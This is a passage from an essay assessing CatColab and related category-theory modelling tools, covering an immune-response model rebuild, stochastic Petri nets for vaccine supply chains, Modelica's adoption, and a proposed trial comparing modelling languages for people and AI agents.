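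| 0.5 Sandpiper | March 2026 | Joining of Petri nets, display of the generated equations, database definitions in SQL | A bug, now fixed, could make documents impossible to open |
| 0.6 Starling | June 2026 | Joining of stock-flow diagrams, polynomial differential equations, edit history | The built-in Julia service runs only a proof of concept |

Topos Institute's blog had announced no later release by late November 2026.

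In version 0.6, every logic lets users join models by sharing variables. The feature list does not include joining by signals, which a thermostat needs. Petri nets have three analyses: a simulation with differential equations, a simulation of random individual events, and a model checker that tests whether the net can reach a given state. A user could enter the vaccine store's heat equation and simulate a power cut, since the equation is a polynomial. But none of these analyses could prove that the store stays below 8 °C for a range of outside temperatures.

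CatColab's developers have become more cautious about who could use it. Carlson (2025), in *CatColab 0.2*, thought it was ready for scientists to explore adopting. Eleven months later, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) said that it had reached the stage where serious conversations with experts from other disciplines could start.

### Rebuilding a model of the immune response

One of those conversations was a workshop on global health in January 2026, which Tim Hosgood of Topos organised with Nina Fefferman and Mary Lou Zeeman. Fefferman and Zeeman had helped write a 2023 model that uses six differential equations to describe how the body fights a respiratory virus. In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) rebuilt it as a diagram so that the two could point to anything that looked wrong.

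The exercise shows what a diagram can add to equations. Write V for virus, I for infected cells and F for interferons, proteins that help cells resist the virus. Among other terms, the equations contain

dI/dt = … − δI

dV/dt = … + pI

dF/dt = … + qI.

Hosgood drew several diagrams that fit these terms. Here are two of them, where a dotted arrow means that the process doesn't use up the cell:

```
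one event                        three separate processes

               ┌──► V            I ───► death
I ──► death ───┤                 I ┄┄┄► virus production ──────► V
               └──► F            I ┄┄┄► interferon production ─► F
```

In the left diagram, a cell releases its virus and interferons as it dies, while in the right one it produces them throughout its life. If δ is 0.5 per day and p is 5 per day, an infected cell produces an average of 5/0.5 = 10 virus particles in both cases. But in the right diagram, a cell has a 0.5/5.5 ≈ 9% chance of dying before it produces any, whereas in the left one it always releases ten. Both diagrams give the same differential equations, but simulations of individual cells would differ, and the difference could affect whether a small infection dies out.

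The brackets in another equation also affect how a biologist interprets it. The term m₁V(1 − B) describes B-cells whose activation slows as their level B approaches 1. Multiplied out, it becomes m₁V − m₁VB, which suggests that the virus activates B-cells at a constant rate and also removes them.

The model didn't fit CatColab's existing rules. Under the usual mass-action rule, each infection removes equal amounts of virus and healthy cells, but the published equations give the two losses different coefficients, β and β′. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added a version of the rule that allows this. Hosgood's final diagram still had warning signs on two processes, the growth of healthy cells and the activation of B-cells. The equations for these processes are also polynomials, so version 0.6 could represent the whole system, at least as a list of terms.

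Hosgood also lists his mistakes, which included reversed arrows, missing terms and swapped labels. In an example from his slides, p ends up on the interferons and q on the virus when he redraws the left diagram with separate processes. He says he often made errors when turning the diagram into equations by hand, a job that CatColab now does. The written version, *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (Hosgood, 2026), presents the exercise as useful for learning and for exposing hidden assumptions. That seems right, but it was the category theorist who learned from it. Nobody measured whether the epidemiologists understood their model better afterwards, or whether they would have found the same assumptions by discussing the equations.

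### Defence programmes and epidemics

DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported an earlier application through its CASCADE programme, which looked for better ways to design systems made of many vehicles, sensors and people. John Foley, Spencer Breiner and colleagues described some of this work in a 2021 paper on operads for designing complex systems, which uses a search-and-rescue fleet as one example. The operad's operations combine small fleets into larger ones, and its rules specify which vehicles can carry which, so a search program that builds fleets this way doesn't spend time on impossible ones. The developers support their approach with worked examples like this one. An ordinary constraint solver given the same rules can also exclude impossible fleets, so showing an advantage would require running both on the same problem.

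ASKEM, a later DARPA programme, aimed to make scientific models faster to build and update. As part of it, Topos and the University of Florida connected CatColab to Decapodes. A user could draw a system of partial differential equations in the browser, send it to Julia and get back an animation, such as one of swirling vortices. Carlson thought this made Decapodes much more usable, but he reported no timings or user tests, and doubted that many readers would manage the set-up. Sixteen months later, running Decapodes through CatColab's own Julia service was still only planned.

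The epidemic work has the clearest link to a practitioner's need. Nathaniel Osgood, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan, worked on Canada's pandemic response and was frustrated that modelling software didn't let experts combine knowledge from different fields. With John Baez and others, he developed StockFlow, the AlgebraicJulia package for stock-flow diagrams. According to Wolchover's March 2026 column in Quanta Magazine, *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, StockFlow has yet to spread among epidemiologists, though Osgood teaches it to his students. The category theorist Tom Leinster told her it was "genuinely something that could be used", a prediction that health agencies would be better placed to confirm.

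A few people outside these projects have borrowed the ideas, which are easier to spread than the software. The IDEMS Podcast's *Introducing George Simmons* describes Topos's influence on a researcher who models farm ecosystems, and the prototype in *Visualizing a platform for live world models* draws on Topos's methods for translating between causal loop diagrams.

### Pharmaceutical supply chains

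HASH, the company leading ARIA's SAILS project, has done the most to find out what an industry wants. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported on its first 35 or so interviews, and the total later passed 80. In the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a collection of essays from the Safeguarded AI programme, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explains why it chose this industry. He writes that planners' decisions have effects several suppliers away, and that many of their safety rules are already definite, such as never delivering a batch that has failed its quality assessment. He also cites estimates of €4 billion a year in wasted refrigerated vaccines in Europe and more than $35 billion a year in worldwide losses from medicines that got too warm or too cold. These figures are for total losses, not the share a model could prevent.

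HASH writes its models as stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs) in its open-source editor, Petrinaut. ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026) explains how SDCPNs extend ordinary Petri nets. Each token marks an item or a condition and carries data, called its colour. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition the data must meet before the transition fires. Transitions can also wait for a random time, and if several are ready, the one with the shortest wait fires first. While a token stays in one place, its data can follow a differential equation.

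A model of a power cut at the vaccine store uses all of these features. One token sits in the place "power off" and carries the temperature T, which starts at 5 °C and follows dT/dt = 0.1(25 − T). The transition "power returns" fires after a random time with a mean of one hour. The transition "spoil" fires as soon as its guard, T > 8, is true, which takes 1.63 hours. The chance that the batch spoils before the power returns is 0.197, the same as in the probabilistic program.

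An SDCPN can therefore represent the store's physics and its random power cuts in one model, which most of the languages in earlier sections could not. Vilkinsons notes that SDCPNs have the same expressive power as general stochastic hybrid systems, and so can describe almost any cyber-physical system. But models in more expressive languages are harder to verify, and he doesn't report a completed safety proof for a real supply chain.

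We also learn little about category theory from the project. In HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), the Oxford researcher Adrián Puerto Aubel recommends Petri nets because of decades of existing theory and verification techniques. CatColab 0.6 can import nets from Petrinaut, but this feature is experimental, and CatColab's own Petri nets are the plain kind, whose tokens carry no data.

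Vilkinsons wrote in May 2026 that HASH was working with companies to develop, test and deploy its systems. A month later he told ARIA (2026) that meaningful progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations into real-world applications. HASH has not named a plant or a warehouse where its models reduced waste. The interviews with 80 practitioners are still valuable because they make the team less likely to build something nobody needs. Notation alone does not stop people from using the same word differently. In the same ARIA interview, one of the HASH founders says that two people can use "model" or "specification" for some time before they notice that they mean different things.

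### What Modelica's adoption depended on

Companies sell some of the competing Modelica tools, so some customers must find them worth paying for. The Topos Institute offers consulting on CatColab but lists no clients on its *CatColab* page.

Three things in Modelica's history may explain the difference. Its predecessor, Dymola, automated work engineers were already doing by hand, so it could help a single user with a single model. Modelica's founders already had models and libraries they wanted to exchange. The free specification let rival companies support the language without depending on each other. Most of CatColab's expected benefit will come only when many people have written models worth joining. Its automatic display of equations is closer to what Dymola offered, since it helps a modeller who works alone.

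Low adoption after two years is not strong evidence against CatColab, since engineers mostly ignored Dymola for more than a decade after Elmqvist's 1978 thesis. But neglect is not a good sign either, because many other neglected languages never caught on.

### Could ordinary software do the same?

Critics doubt that the mathematics is worth the effort. Matteo Capucci, who works in the field, told Wolchover it was "a bit true" that applied category theorists were underdogs whom nobody liked. She found that their methods had not been adopted in climate science, one of the subjects Baez had hoped to improve. Climate models already work well enough, even though scientists join their parts without much mathematical rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic said that when modellers ask how long a rebuild would take, the usual answer is that it needs a big investment before it brings any benefit. If a rebuild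 took 200 hours and saved 5 hours each time the model changed, the team would break even after 40 changes.

The critics can also point out that simpler tools provide many of the advertised benefits. Baez told Wolchover that conventional software lets people confuse 35 dollars with 35 people or 35 doses, because it stores them all as the number 35. But Modelica and libraries for ordinary programming languages let modellers declare units. A nested loop can generate the 100 infection terms for ten age groups. Biologists and chemists have long had software that turns a reaction diagram into differential equations.

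Defenders reply that each of these solutions works for one kind of model, and that the loop produces only a list of terms. A stratified diagram is still a model, which someone can join to another or stratify again, for example by region. Wolchover reports a general feeling in the field that the approach will eventually prove useful as systems become more complex and AI plays a bigger part.

CatColab's releases provide some evidence for this reply. Support for joining models spread from the simplest logics to Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams within six months. The developers seem to have avoided designing a new method of joining for each notation because all of them use the same underlying type theory. But this benefit goes to people who build modelling tools. An epidemiologist who only uses stock-flow diagrams gains nothing from the code's ability to join database schemas too.

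### AI agents as the main users

The effort of learning a notation matters less if AI agents write the models. ARIA wants fleets of AI agents to produce verified models with its toolkit. An agent can read a manual in seconds and has no preferred language to give up. The conversation that Hadzihasanovic described might therefore end differently if an agent could do the rebuild in a weekend.

The CatColab team makes a somewhat different argument in *Changing the frame*, from the ARIA SgAI Notebook. (Topos's blog has two posts with this title, from 18 September and 23 October 2026.) A frame is the language and rules within which someone builds a model. Programmers and spreadsheet users have usually preferred loose frames, which always leave some way to continue. The team thinks language models make loose frames more dangerous, because the models take the easiest route to working code and lack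 the unwritten assumptions that a project depends on. It proposes stricter frames that are enforced by a type checker and easy to change.

The main example is a public data set of US airline tickets. It has three tables: tickets, the separate directions of each ticket, called markets, and individual flights, called coupons. Each coupon names its market and its ticket, and each market names its ticket. The language model first sets up the tables with few restrictions and imports the data. The team then adds the rule

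MktID ; ItinID = ItinID,

which means that going from a coupon to its market and then to that market's ticket must lead to the same ticket as going there directly. If a coupon belongs to a market on one ticket but names a different ticket, the type checker reports it. Once the rule holds, the direct link is redundant, so the team can delete that column and have the software compute it when needed.

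The language model can also suggest rules, such as that every ticket has at least one market. The team says that many, but not all, of the suggestions agree with the data, but gives no numbers. A rule can hold in one sample by chance, so someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the model.

Later, the team asks the language model to move the airport details repeated in all three tables into their own table. The team acknowledges that SQL databases already check rules like those above, but says they make such reorganisations awkward. In category theory, a change of schema is a map from the old schema to the new one, and that map determines how the data is transferred. Only this part of the argument depends on category theory. The rest supports strict languages in general, as does *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, in which software practitioners recommend small, specialised languages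 for working with AI.

The team doesn't want people to leave modelling to machines, because building a model helps people clarify their ideas. It is therefore important that people can read the models, even if agents write most of the text. For example, a supply-chain planner who can't read a model can't notice that it omits the loading dock where vaccines sit in the sun.

Language models may write CatColab poorly because they have seen far less of it than of Python. Evidence from other specialised languages is mixed but hopeful. GPT-5 wrote working proof scripts for KeYmaera X after reading a guide, and repeated checking produced legal SysML v2. Researchers have also begun to test harder tasks. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026) evaluates how well language models can describe real system code in TLA+, a specification language for distributed systems. Such tests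 show whether an AI system can use a particular language. Choosing between languages would require giving the same AI system the same tasks in each, and *Changing the frame* reports no such comparison.

### A comparison that could settle it

Researchers could run the comparison with both people and agents. Outsiders would choose pairs of published models from several fields, and each participant would rebuild both models in a pair, join them, and then change one. Some participants would use CatColab, some Modelica or another typed language, and some Python with its usual libraries. A fourth group would use a diagram editor that generates equations but has no general rules for joining models, to help distinguish the benefits of diagrams from those of category theory. The organisers would also plant errors, such as Hosgood's swapped p and q, and count how many remain at the end.

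The recorded time should include learning the language and fixing failed attempts. Agents should get the same computing budget and guides of similar length. Experts who didn't help build the models should then read each one and state its assumptions, since an agent might write a correct model that nobody else can check.

If 30% of models built with ordinary tools contained a serious error and a new language halved that rate, the trial would need about 120 independent models per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting that many epidemiologists would be expensive, but agents could build the models in days.

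If CatColab beat Python but not Modelica, the benefit would probably come from declared interfaces and automatic checks, which engineers already have. If it did better mainly on tasks that required translating a model between notations, that would support what category theorists claim for their mathematics.
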